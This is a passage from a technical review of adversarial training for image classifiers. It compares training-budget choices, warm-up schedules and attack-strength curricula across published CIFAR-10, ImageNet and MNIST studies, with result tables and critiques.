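| PGD, ε_test = 4 | 1.49 | 56.39 | 65.46 | 67.82 | 68.50 | 66.88 | 65.20 |
| PGD, ε_test = 6 | 0.05 | 35.31 | 50.31 | 55.59 | 58.60 | 59.12 | 58.97 |
| PGD, ε_test = 8 | 0.00 | 19.37 | 36.20 | 44.29 | 48.77 | 51.08 | 52.53 |
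| PGD, ε_test = 10 | 0.00 | 9.63 | 24.41 | 33.58 | 39.64 | 43.21 | 45.67 |
| PGD, ε_test = 12 | 0.00 | 4.28 | 15.48 | 24.16 | 31.17 | 35.74 | 39.27 |
| Common corruptions | 66.00 | 81.97 | 80.19 | 77.83 | 75.46 | 72.62 | 69.37 |

At each of these PGD budgets, every model trained below the test budget did worse than the model trained at it, often by a lot. At a test budget of 8, training at 4 gave 36.20% and training at 8 gave 48.77%. At a test budget of 4, even the model trained at 3 scored 2.9 points lower than the one trained at 4. The WideResNet models all followed the same pattern.

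Training above the test budget did much less harm than training below it. At a test budget of 4, all the ResNet-18 models trained at 5 to 11 beat the one trained at 4, and the model trained at 12 scored only 0.3 points lower. The larger network scored 4.7 points lower in the same test when trained at 12 instead of 4.

The next table shows the best training budget for each test budget, and how many points of accuracy it gained over matched training.

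| ε_test | ResNet-18: best ε_train | Gain | WideResNet-28-10: best ε_train | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.0 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 12 | 3.8 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.5 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Sridhar and colleagues use the term "overdesigning" for training at a larger budget than the expected attack's. They advise a defender to keep increasing the training budget above that level until validation error starts to rise, and to keep the last model before the rise. Each extra budget requires another full training run.

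The paper also says that the best training budget exceeds the test budget by a margin that grows with the test budget. This fits ResNet-18 up to a test budget of 6, but the WideResNet margins are 2, 2, 4 and 2 for the first four test budgets. For ResNet-18 at a test budget of 8, accuracy was still rising when the sweep stopped at a training budget of 12, so the best budget may be higher. The best budget is also uncertain when the accuracy curve is flat. For ResNet-18 at a test budget of 6, the text names both 11 and 9 as the best training budget, while the results table peaks at 10, and all three models are within half a point of one another.

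The sweep has only one training run for each budget, but robust accuracy changes smoothly across the thirteen separately trained networks, which would be unlikely if repeated runs varied by several points.

Sridhar and colleagues' clean accuracies are harder to trust, because they hardly fall as the budget grows. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), a paper on protecting data from unauthorised training, includes a control sweep on unprotected CIFAR-10 images, in which clean accuracy fell from 94.66% at a budget of 0 to 92.37% at 2/255, 89.51% at 4/255 and 84.79% at 8/255. The two studies almost agree at 8/255, but Sridhar and colleagues' models are much less accurate at small budgets.

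Their training settings may explain this. They trained the ordinary model for 50 epochs, although their schedule first cuts the learning rate at epoch 75. For the robust ResNet-18 models, they list a single best stopping point, epoch 76, just after that cut. Models trained at small budgets might have improved with more training time. At a test budget of 8, however, the model trained at 4 would need to gain more than 12 points to catch up with the one trained at 8.

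At the other end of the sweep, the model trained at 12 has a clean accuracy of 83.50%. Its accuracy drops 12.5 points under an attack of size 2, but only another 5.8 points when the attack grows from 2 to 4. Either this model is oddly sensitive to tiny changes, or its clean accuracy is overstated, in which case overdesigning lowers clean accuracy more than the table suggests.

### A stronger test attack, and limits on larger budgets

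Twenty-step PGD can miss successful attacks, so gains of 2 or 3 points need a stronger test. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) provides one on a narrower range of budgets, combining AutoAttack with another attack that targets several wrong classes. The paper's matched CIFAR-10 model had 53.87% accuracy under a forty-step PGD attack and 50.80% under the combination. This 3-point difference is as large as most of the gains from overdesigning.

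The models were trained at attack budgets of 8/255, 8.8/255 or 9.6/255, and all were tested at 8/255. Some runs used only the CIFAR-10 training set, and others added 500,000 images that another classifier had labelled.

| ε_train (× 1/255) | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 8.8 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
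| 9.6 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |

With CIFAR-10 alone, training at 9.6/255 gained 1.0 point of robust accuracy over matched training, for which the paper gives a spread of ±0.23. With the extra images the gain was only 0.4 points, against a spread of ±0.25. So overdesigning still helps under a stronger attack, but the benefit is small and may shrink further when training data is plentiful. Gowal and colleagues tried no budget below 8/255, so their sweep doesn't show how much robust accuracy would be lost with a smaller one.

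They see the larger budget as a way to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, makes this trade more directly by penalising differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. At the matched budget it reached 51.91%, about the same as standard adversarial training at 9.6/255. Gowal and colleagues report, without figures, that a larger budget didn't improve TRADES in the same way. Someone who already uses TRADES may therefore gain little from overdesigning.

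The budget also can't grow indefinitely, because a large enough perturbation changes what an image shows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) notes that CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 still look like the originals, but at larger budgets the correct label begins to change for some of them. Standard adversarial training would then teach the model to keep a label that no longer fits. For attacks of 16/255, the paper aims for robustness only on images that still show the same thing. Overdesigning for a test budget of 8/255 already puts the training budget between 8/255 and 16/255. On video, training at a budget of 12 left Kinfu and Vidal's model with little clean accuracy and didn't help at a test budget of 8.

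All these sweeps depend on the model resisting every perturbation within its training budget, but a model trained with a single-step attack may not. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a model that had suffered catastrophic overfitting during FGSM training at a fixed 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was low at 2/255 but unexpectedly high at 6/255. This can happen because FGSM tries only one perturbation at each budget, and the model had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes.

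### Small budgets for common corruptions

Images can also degrade without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 models at a range of budgets and tested them on these images. Accuracy was 74.6% after ordinary training, 82.7% with a training budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. The prevailing view had been that adversarial training didn't help with corruptions, but Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies had used published robust models without adjusting the budget.

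Their comparison changes the attack as well as its budget. They trained with single-step FGSM at small budgets but switched to ten-step PGD at 8/255 to avoid catastrophic overfitting. FGSM works about as well as PGD when the budget is small enough, so the difference in attacks probably doesn't explain the result.

Training with such a small budget helps even against corruptions that change the image far more than the budget allows. Kireev and colleagues found that typical corruptions move an image about ten times as far, in ℓ2 distance, as the budget of 0.1 that they used for ℓ2 training. A model trained at 0.1 would have little protection against an attack of that size, but blur and snow aren't designed to raise the model's loss, so a small gain in stability helps more against them. Larger budgets reduce clean accuracy too much. The best ℓ∞ model scored 93.3% on clean images, compared with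 95.1% after ordinary training, and when clean accuracy falls further, accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

Sridhar and colleagues found the peak in the same place. ResNet-18 did best on CIFAR-10-C when trained at 2/255 (81.97%), closely followed by 1/255 (81.80%). WideResNet-28-10 also did best at 2/255, the smallest nonzero budget they tried for it. Their model trained at 8/255 beat ordinary training by 9.5 points, which seems to conflict with Kireev and colleagues' result. But their ordinary model was poorly trained and scored only 66.0%, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of training at 8/255.

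Among the same thirteen ResNet-18 networks, a training budget of 2 thus worked best for corruptions and 12 worked best against PGD attacks of size 8. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that the networks' last layers explain the difference. Many units switch off when their input falls below zero. In models trained at smaller budgets, the average input to the final units was further from zero, so a corruption may be less likely to switch them on or off. The evidence is a correlation across models, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by changing those inputs directly.

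The advantage of a small budget is much weaker on larger images. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of full-size photographs, Kireev and colleagues' best ℓ∞ budget raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7%, and their best ℓ2 budget raised it to 48.4%. Other methods can also help more than a small budget. For example, AugMix, which trains on randomly altered images without an attacker, reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Larger budgets continued to narrow the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images, though a model that gives every class an equal probability would also score perfectly on this measure.

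### Small budgets for new tasks, except on low-resolution images

A model trained on one set of images often serves as the starting point for another task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, at ten ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. They then adapted each network to 12 other datasets and measured its clean accuracy on each. In the simplest version, they trained only a new final layer and kept the rest of the network fixed. The table gives results for ResNet-50 in percent. For the "shrunk" rows, they reduced the images to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, before enlarging them again.

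| New task | Pretrained at 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 83.78 | 91.10 | 94.77 | 94.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 63.13 | 74.18 | 79.43 | 78.20 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.21 | 82.51 | 81.21 | 75.42 | 71.07 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 65.49 | 65.95 | 64.23 | 58.90 | 55.77 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.35 | 48.24 | 47.48 | 37.10 | 30.95 |
| Caltech-256, shrunk | 42.73 | 47.52 | 56.12 | 59.79 | 58.67 |
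| Food-101, shrunk | 36.46 | 39.85 | 44.88 | 46.45 | 44.44 |
| Birdsnap, shrunk | 13.85 | 15.42 | 21.74 | 22.98 | 20.70 |

On the ten tasks other than the two CIFAR datasets, ResNet-50 did best at a budget of 1 or less. On seven of these the best budget was at most 0.1, and on one of the seven it was 0, meaning ordinary training. The gains over ordinary training on these seven were small, at 2.1 points for a dataset of textures and less than 1 point for the rest. The losses from large budgets were much bigger than the gains from small ones.

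Salman and colleagues' headline comparison makes the benefit look bigger because it compares the best robust model with the best ordinary model across several architectures. On Food-101, the best robust model scores 69.32% and the best ordinary one 65.73%. Much of that lead comes from their widest network, which rose from 65.04% at a budget of 0 to 69.26% at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the same network rose by 10 points. It would be surprising if such a tiny budget affected this network so much and ResNet-50 so little, so the ordinary version of the wide network may have differed in some other way.

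*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) retested the published ResNet-50 models. Those trained at larger budgets did worse on both clean and corrupted ImageNet images. They also did worse on clean images from new tasks, though the drop was smaller. Adversarial pretraining showed no sign of helping the adapted models withstand corruptions.

Salman and colleagues found two exceptions, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where ResNet-50 did best at a budget of 3. They suspect this has to do with fine detail. Suppose a single pixel determines the class of an image, and its value differs by δ between the two classes. A model trained to ignore any change up to ε can't use that pixel if ε is larger than δ, while an ordinary model can. CIFAR images have little fine detail to lose, because enlarging them for an ImageNet network spreads each original pixel over many new ones.

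The results on shrunk images support this idea. Once all 12 datasets had the same low resolution, ResNet-50 did best with a budget of 3 on nine of them, 1 on two and 5 on one. But shrinking also makes the images less like the sharp photographs in ImageNet, and ordinary features may work less well on such images. Salman and colleagues don't consider their evidence conclusive. Under either explanation, a small pretraining budget works better for tasks with detailed images, and a large one for tasks with low-resolution ones.

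## Raising the budget while training image models from scratch

Kinfu and Vidal's largest gains on video came from a budget that rose during training. The image models in the previous section were all trained with a fixed budget, so their results don't establish whether a rising budget helps on images too. A schedule that ends at the full budget can help only by changing the path the weights take during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the benefit is small and disappears in comparison with the strongest baseline. At much larger budgets, the network may not learn at all unless the budget rises gradually at first.

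### Steps, convergence or budget

Curriculum learning means training on easy examples before hard ones. In adversarial training, the easy examples are weakly attacked images, and there are several ways to weaken an attack. Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, began without any attack and gradually increased the number of PGD steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, objected that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of strength because extra steps can overshoot, and proposed controlling how closely each attack approaches a maximum of the loss. Liu and colleagues raised ε instead.

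Cai's and Wang's curricula keep the budget fixed and improve the attack's optimisation over the course of training, while Liu's changes the budget itself. The two approaches overlap a little, because an attack that stops after one or two small steps often ends well inside its budget. Still, most of the evidence on step and convergence schedules concerns optimisation quality, so it doesn't show whether the budget should rise.

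### A measure of how well an attack has converged

Wang and colleagues call their measure the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, taken at the current perturbation δ. Then

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle \delta'-\delta,\;g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,g\rangle .$$

The angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers pixel by pixel and add up the results. The maximum asks how much more loss the attack could gain by moving anywhere else in its budget, if the loss were a straight-line function with slope g. The best move pushes every pixel to the edge of the budget in the direction of its gradient, which gives the term ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients. Rewriting the formula one pixel at a time makes it easier to read:

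$$c(\delta)=\sum_i |g_i|\,\bigl(\varepsilon-\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\delta_i\bigr).$$

Each pixel contributes to the FOSC the distance it could still move in the direction that increases the loss, multiplied by the size of its gradient. For example, two pixels might have gradients of +0.5 and −0.2 and a budget of 8. If the perturbation is +8 and −8, neither pixel can move any further in that direction, and the FOSC is 0. If it is +8 and +3, the second pixel could still move 11 units down, so the FOSC is 0.2 × 11 = 2.2. A lower value means the attack has converged better.

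FOSC is zero at poor local maxima and wherever the gradient vanishes, so a value of zero doesn't prove that the attack found the worst perturbation. Because FOSC scales with the gradient, a network that barely reacts to its input will have a low FOSC even if the attack searches badly.

FOSC tracked attack strength well on an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. When Wang and colleagues sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC approached zero. They also measured FOSC during 120 epochs of training and found that PGD reached much lower values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on, though small gradients in a barely trained network could produce the same pattern.

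Better support comes from a direct test that replaced PGD with single-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs, with the same budget, and then continued with PGD. The final model was more robust, and the share of late attacks with a FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. Early attacks of poorer quality did no harm in this setting and seem to have helped.

### The dynamic schedule and its results

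Wang and colleagues turned this finding into a schedule that sets a target for the FOSC and lowers it each epoch:

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\;0\right)$$

Here t is the epoch and T′ is the epoch at which the target reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, out of 120 epochs. The target is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0 for the last 20 epochs. For each batch, PGD starts from a random point and takes up to ten steps of size ε/4. After every step, the algorithm computes the FOSC of each image and stops attacking those that have reached the target. Early in training, many images receive only a few steps, while at the end nearly all receive the full ten.

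The table shows percent accuracy at 8/255 for models trained with this schedule, a fixed PGD attack, and Cai's curriculum. The last column shows accuracy against the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses a different loss from ordinary PGD. Wang and colleagues ran it for 30 steps.

| Network | Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Fixed | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
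| Eight-layer | Rising number of steps | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight-layer | Falling FOSC target | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet | Fixed | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet | Rising number of steps | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet | Falling FOSC target | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Raising the number of steps improved the small network's clean accuracy but added almost nothing under PGD. On the large network, it lowered accuracy under C&W by 4.5 points. The FOSC schedule did better, gaining 2.4 and 2.9 points under PGD, but only 0.9 and 0.5 under C&W. AutoAttack didn't yet exist, so there was no standard way to check whether the gains would shrink further. The fixed-attack WideResNet's clean and PGD figures are identical to those Mądry and colleagues published, so this baseline probably wasn't freshly trained.

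Wang and colleagues found that their schedule's advantage over fixed PGD shrank as they lowered the training and test budgets together from 8/255 to 2/255. They expected this, because a smaller budget makes the inner maximisation easier.

Their paper includes a convergence theorem as well, but the theorem doesn't explain why weak early attacks would help. It assumes that the loss is smooth, that it curves downward around each image by at least a constant μ, and that the FOSC never exceeds some bound c̄. After T updates, the average squared gradient of the training objective is then at most

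$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\bar c}{\mu}.$$

Here σ measures the noise in the gradients, Δ is the distance between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and L and L_θx describe how abruptly the gradients can change. More training shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with better attacks. A larger c̄ always weakens the guarantee, so the theorem supports using good attacks late in training but doesn't establish whether poor ones have any advantage early.

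### Linear and cosine warm-up

For a schedule that changes the budget, Liu and colleagues offer two formulas. With d as the current epoch and D as the length of the warm-up, they are:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{lin}}(d)=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac{d}{D}+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\tfrac12\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\right)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

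The training procedure raises any negative budget to 0 and lowers any budget above the target to the target. A designer can therefore set ε_min below zero to begin with some clean epochs, or ε_max above the target to reach full strength before the warm-up ends. Suppose ε_min is 0, ε_max is 10, the target is 8 and the warm-up lasts 20 epochs. The linear budget is 2.5 at epoch 5, 5 at epoch 10 and 7.5 at epoch 15, and it reaches 8 at epoch 16. The cosine budget starts more slowly, at about 1.5 at epoch 5, but matches the linear budget at epoch 10 and reaches 8 by epoch 15.

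Liu and colleagues had found that large budgets make the loss harder to optimise, and they intended the warm-up to make early training easier. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did. They sped up training at low learning rates and kept it from diverging at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead didn't have the same effect.

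They also tried a periodic version on CIFAR-10. It resets the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150 of 200, saves the model at the end of each period, and combines the three saved models into an ensemble. Training takes no extra compute, but each prediction requires running three networks.

The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better. The test budget is 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR uses the difference of logits ratio loss. Square is a random search attack that uses no gradients.

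| Setting | Budget | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Constant | 1.56 | 15.18 | 14.70 | 19.58 |
| | Cosine | 1.08 | 14.36 | 13.46 | 16.78 |
| | Linear | 1.06 | 13.91 | 13.17 | 17.05 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | Constant | 28.25 | 58.18 | 58.65 | 54.37 |
| | Cosine | 25.06 | 57.83 | 58.88 | 53.95 |
| | Linear | 23.56 | 57.74 | 58.39 | 53.66 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, resets and ensemble | Constant | 28.33 | 55.45 | 56.56 | 52.85 |
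| | Cosine | 23.91 | 54.44 | 55.80 | 51.41 |
| | Linear | 21.88 | 54.32 | 55.63 | 51.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Constant | 18.62 | 57.26 | 56.60 | 50.59 |
| | Cosine | 18.43 | 56.16 | 55.77 | 49.60 |
| | Linear | 18.55 | 55.69 | 55.45 | 49.66 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, resets and ensemble | Constant | 21.00 | 50.29 | 50.98 | 46.84 |
| | Cosine | 19.90 | 49.71 | 50.54 | 46.19 |
| | Linear | 20.26 | 49.73 | 50.68 | 46.47 |

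On ResNet-18, linear warm-up lowered the APGD-CE error from 57.26% to 55.69%. Repeated runs varied by less than 0.2 points, so this gain of 1.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With a constant budget, resets and the ensemble lowered the error much more, to 50.29%. Adding linear warm-up to them lowered it only to 49.73%, so 7.0 points of the total 7.5-point improvement came without changing the budget.

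In VGG, an older type of convolutional network, linear warm-up without resets mainly reduced clean error, by 4.7 points. It cut APGD-CE error by only 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Under APGD-DLR, the cosine schedule did slightly worse than the constant budget, an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that warm-up is consistently better.

On MNIST, the random search fooled every model more often than the gradient attacks did, which suggests gradient masking. The Square column is therefore the most reliable for MNIST, and it shows a gain of about 2.5 points for either schedule. The true errors may be higher, because the table doesn't give the total number of images on which at least one attack succeeds.

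### A stronger baseline at 8/255

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested warm-up in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, as one of many training details that researchers tend to overlook. They raised ε linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs, and tested the models with PGD and AutoAttack. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Test | Constant | 10 epochs | 15 epochs | 20 epochs |
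|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 82.52 | 82.64 | 82.75 | 82.78 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.51 | 48.44 | 48.17 | 48.48 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Clean | 86.07 | 86.66 | 86.43 | 86.73 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.19 | 51.88 | 52.06 | 51.70 |

None of the six warm-up runs beat the constant budget under AutoAttack. They scored at most 0.5 points lower, and the runs do not appear to have been repeated, so warm-up probably made no difference to robustness. Clean accuracy rose slightly in all six.

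Liu and colleagues found that warm-up helped on the same network, dataset and budget, probably because their baseline was weaker. Their ResNet-18 kept 42.7% accuracy under APGD-CE with a constant budget and 44.3% with warm-up. Pang and colleagues' constant-budget model kept 48.5% under the full AutoAttack, which should be the harder test. That is close to the 49.0% that the constant-budget ensemble of three models kept under APGD-DLR.

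Robust overfitting would explain much of this difference. Liu and colleagues reported results for the single models after epoch 200, when robust accuracy on test data may have been falling for a long time. Pang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD. A warm-up delays full-strength training, which could also delay overfitting, so it might help a model that trains too long but not one that stops in time. Evaluating Liu's runs at their best epoch would be enough to test this, but neither group did so.

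Other settings matter much more than the warm-up. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points. If a schedule beats a baseline from another paper by one or two points, the gain may therefore come from better settings rather than the schedule.

They also tested a method by Zhang and colleagues (2020) that stops each PGD attack early and allows it more steps as training goes on. On ResNet-18, the best of three versions raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 46.6%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only 0.9 points. This shows that testing with PGD can understate the robustness lost by training with a weaker attack, though it doesn't test Wang and colleagues' schedule, which removes its early stopping by the end of training.

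Pang and colleagues compared 21 CIFAR-10 recipes from 2018 to 2020 and marked only two as warming up the perturbation. One was Cai's curriculum, which raises the number of steps. The other, by Qin and colleagues (2019), raised ε from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs. All the models in these comparisons were convolutional networks, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

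### Replacing the early attacks with clean images

The most extreme way to delay the budget is to train without attacks until some epoch, then switch to the full attack. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) tried this in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, mainly to save time, since ten-step PGD made training six to seven times slower on their hardware. Their experiment also tests whether early attacks matter.

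Gupta and colleagues first tested a finished, adversarially trained model on attacks computed against earlier versions of itself. Attacks from the early epochs barely fooled it, and they concluded that such attacks contribute little to robustness. This doesn't quite follow, since the model may resist the early attacks because it trained on them. Removing those attacks from training is a better test of how much they contribute.

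The method switches to PGD once the training loss on clean images levels off, meaning it comes within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs. The next table compares this method with PGD from the start, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "stopped early" runs ended soon after the learning rate first dropped, once the loss on clean test images had settled.

| Network | Hours, PGD throughout | Hours, delayed | Robust, PGD throughout | Robust, delayed | Clean, PGD throughout | Clean, delayed |
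|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, stopped early | 10.9 | 4.1 | 49.2 | 53.6 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 41.1 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-50, stopped early | 5.0 | 1.8 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 1.9 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 71.0 | 69.9 |

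Removing the early attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points and sometimes seemed to raise it. On CIFAR-100, removing them left robust accuracy unchanged, at 15.2% for ResNet-50 and 14.2% for ResNet-18, and raised clean accuracy by at least 2 points.

The ResNet-18 results fit the idea that a delay helps by limiting overfitting. The delay gained 3.4 points of robust accuracy in full-length runs, but only 0.5 when both runs stopped early. The WideResNet results don't fit, because the advantage grew from 1.2 to 4.4 points with early stopping. The robust accuracies in the table were measured with ten-step PGD. Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of steps and the test budget, and tried attacks computed against separately trained copies of the network, but they used only PGD, so some of the gains may be smaller than they look. Their baselines are also weak. Their ResNet-18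 baseline had 37.0% robust accuracy, while Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 kept 53.6% under a ten-step PGD attack with five restarts.

When Gupta and colleagues waited until after the learning rate had dropped to switch from clean to adversarial images, both clean and robust accuracy fell because the weights could then change too little to adapt. At 8/255, training can begin without attacks, but the network still needs a period of adversarial training at a high learning rate.

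### Budgets that a network can't learn from the start

The case for warm-up is stronger when the target budget is so large that ordinary adversarial training fails. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) explains this failure using an image's margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. The paper proves that when the budget ε is below an image's margin, an update that lowers the worst-case loss raises a lower bound on the margin. When ε is above the margin, the same update raises only an upper bound, and the margin itself may shrink. In that case the worst perturbation lies well beyond the decision boundary, and reducing the loss there doesn't have to push the boundary away from the image. Starting with a small ε keeps the budget below more of the margins while they grow.

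To test this, Ding and colleagues raised the budget linearly from zero to its target over 50 epochs, a method they call PGDLS, for "PGD with linear scaling". The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with budgets in units of 1/255. The test attack is stronger than plain PGD because it combines ten random starts with attacks computed against 31 other models and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

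| Target budget | Schedule | Clean | ε_test = 8 | ε_test = 16 | ε_test = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Constant | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| 8 | Rising | 85.63 | 46.19 | 12.22 | 1.48 |
| 16 | Constant | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
| 16 | Rising | 70.68 | 47.00 | 21.72 | 6.54 |
| 24 | Constant | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| 24 | Rising | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 |

At targets of 8 and 16, the schedule raised or lowered robust accuracy by at most one percentage point, much as Pang and colleagues found. At 24, the constant budget produced a model that did little better than guessing among ten classes, while the rising budget produced one with 58.36% clean accuracy.

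Even so, the two models trained at 24 score the same when tested at 24. A model that always gives the same answer is right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, and no attack can change its answer. The rising budget kept training from failing but didn't make the model usefully robust at 24. It helped at smaller test budgets. When tested at 16, the model trained with the rising budget scored 23.76%, about a point more than the model trained at a constant 16. Overdesigning helped a little here too, but only with warm-up, and it lowered clean accuracy by 10.5 points.

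Results on MNIST are more favourable to raising the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training failed to lower the loss at budgets above about 0.35, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. When they instead raised the budget from zero by 0.01 each epoch, the model reached 95% accuracy at a test budget of 0.3, 91% at 0.4 and 98% on clean digits. A model trained at a constant 0.3 reached 91% at a test budget of 0.3 and 15% at 0.4.

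A constant budget does not always fail on MNIST, however. Liu and colleagues trained their LeNet at a constant 0.4 and reached a clean error of 1.56%. Shaeiri and colleagues tried other learning rates, optimisers and networks without success, but Liu's result suggests that a constant budget can work in a narrower range of settings. Warm-up may help mostly by removing the need to search for those settings.

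On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues tried linear and exponential schedules and reported, without giving figures, that the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Ding and colleagues succeeded with a rising budget at 24/255 on the same dataset, so the particular schedules or training settings probably caused the failure.

Shaeiri and colleagues had more success raising the budget in a single jump. They trained ResNet-50 at 8/255 for 150 epochs and then for 5 more at a larger budget. The table gives percent accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack.

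| Training budget (× 1/255) | Clean | ε_test = 8 | ε_test = 16 | ε_test = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8, then 16 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8, then 32 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Five epochs at 16/255 raised accuracy at that test budget from 18% to 32% and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Raising the budget to 32/255 eliminated most of the clean accuracy and produced a model only slightly better than guessing at 32/255. The table doesn't show that the first stage was necessary for training at 16/255, because it includes no model trained at a constant 16/255. Ding and colleagues found such training possible with a different network.

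High accuracy at a very large budget also needs careful checking. The same method produced an MNIST model that appeared to keep 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into uniform grey. PGD with more, smaller steps cut this to 30%, and a version that used the full gradient instead of its sign cut it to between 14% and 20%. The model had learned to defeat the coarse attack used in training. The model trained up to 0.4 withstood the same stronger attacks, and Shaeiri and colleagues found no PGD settings that lowered its accuracy.

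These jumps worked only when the starting weights came from adversarial training. When Shaeiri and colleagues started from an ordinarily trained model, training at large budgets still failed. Gupta and colleagues could switch directly from clean images to full-strength attacks at 8/255, but for much larger budgets, a network seems to need some robustness before it can learn more.

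## Raising the budget while fine-tuning a pretrained model

Developers often build an image classifier by downloading a network already trained on a large collection of images, replacing its last layer, and continuing training on a smaller dataset for the new task. Most networks in public repositories were trained without attacks, so they start fine-tuning with little or no robustness. If fine-tuning uses attacks at a constant budget, the network may barely learn the new task. Raising the budget slowly from zero usually prevents this, and it helps far more here than in training from scratch at 8/255.

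Most of the evidence comes from *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025). It used five datasets with few training images: Caltech-256 (everyday objects), CUB (200 bird species), Dogs (120 breeds), Cars (196 models) and Aircraft (100 variants).

### How a constant budget fails

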